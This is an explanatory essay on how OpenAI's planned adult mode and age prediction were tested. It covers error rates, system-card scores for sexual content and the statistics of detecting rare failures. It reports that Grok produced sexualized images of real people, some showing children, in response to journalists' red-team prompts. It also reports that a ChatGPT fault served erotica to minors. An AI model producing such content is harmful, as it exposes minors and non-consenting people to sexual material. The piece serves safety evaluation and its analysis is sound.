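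Altman promised erotica for "verified adults", and OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that adults would be able to verify their age to access adult-specific features. If every user of adult mode had needed an ID check, a wrong age prediction would not have been enough to let a minor in. But journalists wrote as if it would be enough, and OpenAI never published the final design. According to the current help page, ChatGPT doesn't show the option to verify to accounts it already treats as adult.

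The Decoder, citing the WSJ, reports that the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so if that rate had applied to all of them, about 12 million would have passed as adults. Keegan describes the 12% the same way in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*.

Other outlets reported an "error rate" above ten percent without specifying which error. Futurism used this wording for the WSJ's figure, Engadget used it for the FT's, and Axios wrote that ChatGPT failed to predict users' ages with an error rate above 10%. An overall error rate would also count adults whom the system mistakes for minors. The two measures can differ greatly, as the table shows for 100 million minors and 800 million adults. The rates in the table are invented, except for the 12% of minors in the first row.

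| Minors classed as adults | Adults classed as minors | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million (12%) | 16 million (2%) | 3.1% |
| 1 million (1%) | 107 million (13.4%) | 12% |

The first system would make far fewer mistakes in total but let in twelve times as many minors. For adult mode, the share of minors classed as adults matters more, while the share of adults classed as minors mainly determines how many adults have to prove their age. After the worldwide rollout in January 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were stuck in teen mode and worried that fixing the mistake would mean giving up their privacy.

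OpenAI told the FT that its age prediction "performs in line with industry standards" (quoted by Futurism) and that it was still working on accuracy (reported by Engadget). Even if that is true, the system may not have been accurate enough for erotica. An error rate that is acceptable for hiding violent images from most teenagers could still expose millions of them to sexual chats. An age error also affects everything a person does with an account, whereas a content filter that misses one message can still catch the next.

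The 12% figure may also understate how often the system misses minors who lie about their age. ChatGPT automatically applies the teen restrictions to users who say at sign-up that they are under 18. If the WSJ's figure includes those users, the error rate for the others must be higher than 12%. For example, if 70% of minors gave their real age and were all classified correctly, the system would have to miss 40% of the rest to reach 12% overall.

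A test in September 2026 suggests that the system can miss even obvious cases. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute reported that testers posing as young teenagers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about subjects such as puberty, middle-school homework and needing a lift from their parents. No account switched to the teen version, even when testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

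A few test accounts can't establish how many real teenagers the system misses, and these accounts had only a week of history, while OpenAI's system uses patterns over time. But the chatbot's answers show that the information was available in the conversation and the age gate didn't act on it. In adult mode, an erotic model could at least have been trained to stop whenever a user mentioned being a minor, whatever the account's age category.

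The restrictions worked better once an account was in the teen group. In tests on teen accounts, ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, before and after the August launch of ChatGPT for Teens. It was less consistent with indirect role-play, and answered as a partner would when testers asked "Are you cheating on me?" The refusals only protect teenagers whom the system has identified.

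### The ChatGPT fault of April 2025

Knowing a user's age doesn't help if the system fails to apply the right rules. In April 2025, a fault in ChatGPT let accounts registered to minors receive erotica. OpenAI had loosened its rules on sexual content that February. Its age prediction system did not exist yet, but OpenAI didn't need it to identify these users as minors because they had given ages under 18.

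The timing suggests that relaxing rules for adults carries a risk, although it doesn't prove that the February change caused the fault. A model that refuses erotica for everyone protects minors even if the software ignores their age. Once the model may write erotica for some users, every part of the system has to pass on the right age category and act on it. Tests that use only adult accounts would not reveal a failure to do this for minors.

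### Grok's sexual images

Grok's failures in early 2026 show the risk of safeguards that cover only some of the ways to reach a model. xAI had been more willing than OpenAI to allow sexual content, and by October 2025 it had introduced sexually explicit chatbot companions, according to Fortune (2025). The later scandal mainly involved images. Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported that X users had Grok digitally undress people in photos, at a peak of thousands of times an hour in its public replies. Some of the images showed children.

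xAI's first response, on 9 January, was to limit image generation on X to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that people could still generate pictures for free in the separate Grok app. X then announced broader curbs, which blocked sexualised images in Grok's public posts and added restrictions in unspecified places where such content is illegal.

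In Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine journalists tested what the Grok chatbot would still produce after the new curbs. They gave it clothed photos of themselves and each other, asked it to put the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and told it in invented backstories that the person had not agreed. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the images would be used to degrade the person.

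A second round in late January produced such images for 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%, down from 82%. With so few prompts, the difference could be due to chance. xAI didn't answer questions about whether it had changed anything between the rounds. The reporters didn't request full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the test doesn't show whether Grok would have produced those.

By then, Grok's public account on X was producing fewer sexualised images, so the curbs had worked to some extent where X applied them. But the private chatbot still complied with requests for such images. OpenAI's adult mode would have had a similar problem if users could move an erotic conversation between products, or from a verified account to one with different rules.

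ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined identical or nearly identical prompts. The reporters also stated the lack of consent outright, so the requests were probably not too subtle for a chatbot to recognise. Grok's failure therefore differed from the problem OpenAI reportedly faced in adult mode, where the decisive fact might be buried in a long story. The prompts concerned photos of real people, so the results are weak evidence of how accurately a filter could separate permitted from forbidden scenes in fiction.

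## What OpenAI's safety tests show

OpenAI publishes a safety report called a system card with each major model. The cards include scores for sexual content, but OpenAI has published none for a model that was allowed to write erotica. The existing scores measure how well ordinary ChatGPT models avoid prohibited sexual content. They are only indirect evidence of how well an adult mode model would have separated permitted scenes from forbidden ones.

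### How OpenAI scores an answer

OpenAI's main tests are its Production Benchmarks, sets of difficult conversations based on real use. It introduced them because its models had begun to score nearly perfectly on older tests. The model under test writes an answer, and another language model grades it. The score, not_unsafe, is the share of answers that don't break OpenAI's content policy. A score of 0.97 means the grader found violations in 3% of the answers. In September 2026, OpenAI began calling this measure the safe completion rate.

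The score doesn't distinguish a refusal from a helpful answer that follows the rules, so a model that refused everything would score a perfect 1. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* uses a separate score for over-refusal, called not_overrefuse.

OpenAI runs the benchmarks without system-level safeguards, so an answer that fails might never have reached a user. For the August 2026 card, it also set the models to their lowest reasoning level, because most people use ChatGPT that way. They might do better with more time to check a request against the rules.

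OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average use, because it built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Most conversations are much easier. OpenAI also chose some of the test conversations because older models had failed them, which puts those models at a disadvantage. A newer model can therefore score higher without being safer overall.

### Scores for sexual content

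The August 2026 card compares six ChatGPT models. "Sexual" covers disallowed sexual content in general, and "sexual/minors" covers sexual content involving minors.

| Model | Sexual | Sexual/minors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.888 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.836 | 0.829 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.970 | 0.939 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.914 | 0.922 |
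| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.974 | 0.966 |

The two scores rank the six models in the same order, and their correlation is 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. One would expect this if the models used much the same boundary for all sexual content, so that loosening it for one kind loosened it for the others.

Other explanations are possible. Both categories may contain similar conversations, and a grader that was too strict or too lenient about sexual text would shift both scores. OpenAI may also have added training data for both categories at the same time. The comparison covers only six models, three of which are versions of GPT-5.5 Instant. The "sexual" score also correlates at about 0.8 with the scores for gore and violent crime in the same table, so part of the pattern may come from some models being more cautious in general.

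An earlier pair of scores has the same weakness. When OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant between August and October 2025, its score for exploitative sexual content rose from 0.785 to 0.910, and its score for sexual content involving minors rose from 0.906 to 0.959. Almost every other category improved too, including personal data and threatening harassment. The update could therefore have made the model safer on many subjects without there being any special connection between the two sexual categories.

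Results for the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant and for GPT-5.6 Sol give some evidence that failure rates for disallowed sexual content and for content involving minors can change separately. The rate for disallowed sexual content nearly tripled between the two models, from 3.0% to 8.6%, a statistically significant increase. The rate for content involving minors rose from 6.1% to 7.8%. That increase was not statistically significant, but a small test can easily miss a real change. With 250 conversations, for example, failures would have risen from about 15 to about 20, and chance alone often produces a difference of that size.

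OpenAI doesn't say in the card how many conversations each test used. The models' scores for extremism are 0.943, 0.925 and 0.906, which match three, four and five failures out of 53. That set may therefore be quite small, though the sets for sexual content could be larger.

The "sexual" score also combines erotica about consenting adults with incest and non-consent, which adult mode would have had to tell apart. OpenAI responded to Sol's low score with a filter against graphic erotic content, which suggests that many of the failures were ordinary explicit scenes. Adult mode's rules would have allowed some of them.

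The score would be hard to use to track a retrained model. A grader using the old policy would fail the model whenever it wrote a scene that the new policy permits. If the grader used the new policy, the score could rise even if the model wrote forbidden scenes as often as before, because permitted erotica would no longer count against it.

In December 2025, when OpenAI was still planning adult mode, its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexualised text than earlier models did. OpenAI's testing suggested that this had not affected how the model handled other disallowed sexual content or content involving minors. If that is right, this is the clearest public example of a model becoming more willing to write erotica without the spillover that fine-tuning experiments have found in other subjects.

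OpenAI gave no figures with that statement, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was or what increase in forbidden content the tests could have detected. The change was also probably much smaller than the one adult mode needed. OpenAI treated it as a problem and added system-level safeguards to limit it, which it probably wouldn't have done if the model had been writing what the company wanted.

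### A forecast from real conversations

The benchmarks use unusually hard cases, so OpenAI has a different method for estimating how often a new model will break the rules in everyday use. It calls the method deployment simulation. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, the company describes how it tested GPT-5.6 Sol:

1. It took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5. It used only text conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.
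2. It removed the last answer from each conversation and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one.
3. An automated system labelled the new answers for disallowed content.
4. OpenAI compared the results with a simulation of GPT-5.5 made in the same way, so that flaws in the method would affect both models.

Disallowed sexual content was forecast to rise from 0.05% of turns to 0.07%, a 40% increase. The new rate would be about eight times the forecast for harassment. OpenAI judged that the rate was still low and that the model met its safety standard.

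OpenAI checked the change with a two-sided Fisher exact test, which calculates how likely a difference at least as extreme as the one observed would be if both models had the same rate. It counted a result as significant if this probability was below 0.1. With 100,000 conversations for each model, 50 violations against 70 would give a probability of about 0.08, which is significant by OpenAI's threshold but not by the more usual one of 0.05.

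The company also tested several categories without correcting for the number of tests. Even if none of ten categories had changed, there would be a 65% chance that at least one change would appear significant. In OpenAI's results, only sexual content and mental health showed significant changes, and mental health improved. The forecast is therefore fairly weak evidence by itself. The August benchmark points the same way, though it compared a later version of Sol with a different predecessor.

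OpenAI's simulated rates for GPT-5.5 typically differed from the model's actual rates by a factor of 1.2, and by more in the rarest categories of behaviour. OpenAI considers most of these differences consistent with chance.

Sol's 8.6% failure rate in the August benchmark is more than 100 times the forecast of 0.07%. The difference illustrates OpenAI's warning about hard cases, but part of it arises because the forecast covers all ChatGPT turns, most of which have nothing to do with sex. If 1% of turns were sexual, violations in 0.07% of all turns would amount to 7% of the sexual ones. A much larger share of turns would have been sexual in adult mode, so the rate across all ordinary ChatGPT use would have been a poor guide to the rate there.

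A deployment simulation of adult mode would also have lacked suitable conversations, because many users had presumably stopped asking for scenes that ChatGPT would refuse. People who had verified their age to get erotica would have asked for different things and had longer conversations. The method replaces only the last answer, so it can't show whether a new model would lead a story into forbidden content over many turns.

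OpenAI could have solved part of this problem by running a small trial with consenting adults, then using those conversations to simulate how later versions would respond. The first trial would still have had to rely on other tests.

### Tests for users under 18

OpenAI's August 2026 card was the first to include separate tests for users under 18. These apply stricter rules, so an answer acceptable for an adult can count as a failure. On sexual content, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.888 at first and 0.962 after its June update. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.971 and GPT-5.6 Luna 0.984. OpenAI described the newest scores as gains but found no statistically significant difference from the GPT-5.5 versions.

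OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, reports that GPT-6 Luna scored 0.904 on sexual content, lower than GPT-5.6 Luna. Its failure rate was 9.6%, six times the earlier model's 1.6%. Even in a test with only 200 conversations, failures would have risen from about 3 to about 19, which would rarely happen by chance. OpenAI was replacing GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-6 Luna for free users of ChatGPT.

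Besides the problems with sexual content, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026), in *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了*, reported declines on self-harm and gore. Luna's score also fell from 0.927 to 0.734 on the under-18 test of emotional reliance, which checks whether a model encourages teenagers to depend on it emotionally. The 0.927 matches the figure in the August card, which suggests that OpenAI had not changed that test much.

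The site's headline describes GPT-6 as refusing less and talking more, and both could have contributed to the decline. Cui and colleagues found that models that refuse fewer harmless requests also tend to refuse fewer harmful ones. Longer answers also leave more room for content that breaks the rules, and Luna's average answer on one set of medical questions grew from 2,920 characters to 5,289.

But a model can refuse less often without becoming less safe. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. It also followed the under-18 rules better. Astra is larger and more capable than Luna, which OpenAI designed to be fast and cheap, so the company may have found it easier to improve both safety and refusal rates in Astra.

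OpenAI has continued to test sexual content under these headings. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, again includes challenging prompts and a section on users under 18. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, so the October scores don't cover its newest models.

The under-18 tests measure what a model does when the system has already told it that the user is a minor. For example, OpenAI tested Astra with the protections for minors in place. The scores therefore don't cover teenagers whom age prediction fails to identify as minors.

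Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested the whole product, including the age gate, which did not react when testers wrote that they were 13. In October 2026 the nonprofit rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" and found failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

OpenAI's models could score well even though the age gate failed, because a model can follow the rules for teenagers in 98% of hard cases and still give a teenager adult answers if the system has the wrong age for them. Adult mode would have needed tests of both the model's answers and the age gate.

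### What a two-sided test would measure

No public score shows how often a model allowed to write erotica still refuses forbidden requests. A useful test would have to measure both how often the model writes permitted scenes and how often it avoids forbidden ones, under the same settings.

Pairs of requests that differ in one decisive fact would work well for this, as they do in training. The table shows invented results for four models. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the model handled both requests correctly.

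| Model | Permitted scenes written | Forbidden scenes avoided | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses all sexual requests | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Writes every scene | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Decides at random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Separates most pairs | 95% | 99% | 94% |

Unlike not_unsafe, the combined score doesn't reward a model for refusing everything, but it treats a wrongful refusal and a forbidden scene as equally bad, as the F1 score does. A developer would need to report all three columns, with separate results for each forbidden category, because a strong score on bestiality could otherwise hide a weak one on sexual content involving minors.

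For permitted requests, the grader would need to check that the model wrote the explicit scene the user requested, not a mild substitute. For forbidden requests, it would need to read the whole answer, since the model might apologize and then comply. The test should also include innocent requests, since the model might add forbidden content on its own.

The test would also need long conversations, which OpenAI already uses in tests on other subjects. In its dynamic benchmarks for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, a simulated user responds to each of the model's answers, and the grader checks every answer instead of only the last. A version for adult mode could introduce a character's age early in a story and then continue for fifty turns, or reveal a family relationship halfway through.

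Testers would need to run each test twice, once without the system-level safeguards to see what the model had learned and once with them to see what users would receive. They would also need the original model's scores for comparison. If the original model had avoided 99.9% of forbidden scenes and the retrained one avoided 99%, the retrained model's score would look good by itself, but it would fail ten times as often as the original.

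### How many trials a rare failure needs

A model might pass hundreds of forbidden requests and still fail too often. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no failures in 300 trials, for example, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. The number of trials grows if the model fails even once:

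| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 780 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 7,800 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 78,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 470,000 | 780,000 |

These numbers apply to each forbidden category separately. If a developer divided 30,000 trials equally among five categories and found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.01% for all five together but 0.05% for each one. Showing that each was below 0.01% would take 150,000 trials in total, again with no failures.

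Testing whether a model fulfills permitted requests takes far fewer prompts than testing whether it refuses forbidden ones. An occasional wrongful refusal does little harm, so nobody needs to show that it almost never happens. If the model fulfills about 95% of permitted requests, testing roughly 1,800 of them would be enough to estimate that rate to within one percentage point.

A language model could easily generate 30,000 test requests, but they might not be independent. If it wrote 100 versions of each of 300 stories, and the model being tested tended to pass or fail all the versions of a story together, the test would provide little more information than 300 trials. Testers would need to vary how the stories reveal someone's age, kinship or lack of consent. They would also have to keep the stories out of the training data, or the model might pass because it had learned those particular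 cases.

Graders have the same base-rate problem as filters. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 trials and the grader wrongly flags 1% of its acceptable answers. In 30,000 trials, the grader would raise about 300 false alarms alongside three real failures, so the raw failure rate would be about 100 times the true rate. People could check all the flagged answers in about ten hours, at two minutes each.

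Answers that the grader wrongly passes are harder to find. If the grader catches a share $s$ of real failures and flags none in $n$ trials, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes about $3/(ns)$. A grader that caught only half of the failures would therefore double the number of trials needed for the same bound. To estimate $s$, people would have to label a separate set of forbidden scenes, which raises legal problems for content involving minors.

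Comparing a model before and after retraining is even harder. Suppose the original wrote a forbidden scene in 0.01% of trials and the retrained one in 0.02%. A tester would need about 240,000 trials of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting this doubling at the usual 5% significance level. OpenAI could probably afford the computing power, but a public benchmark with a few hundred conversations could not detect such a change.

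The acceptable failure rate also depends on how often people try. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of producing a forbidden scene, a user who made 100 attempts would have a 9.5% chance of getting at least one. At 0.01% per attempt, the chance would be about 1%. In some of its tests against deliberate manipulation, OpenAI counts a model as successful only if it resists every attempt in a series. The same measure would suit adult mode, where a user could reword a request or restart a story as often as they liked.
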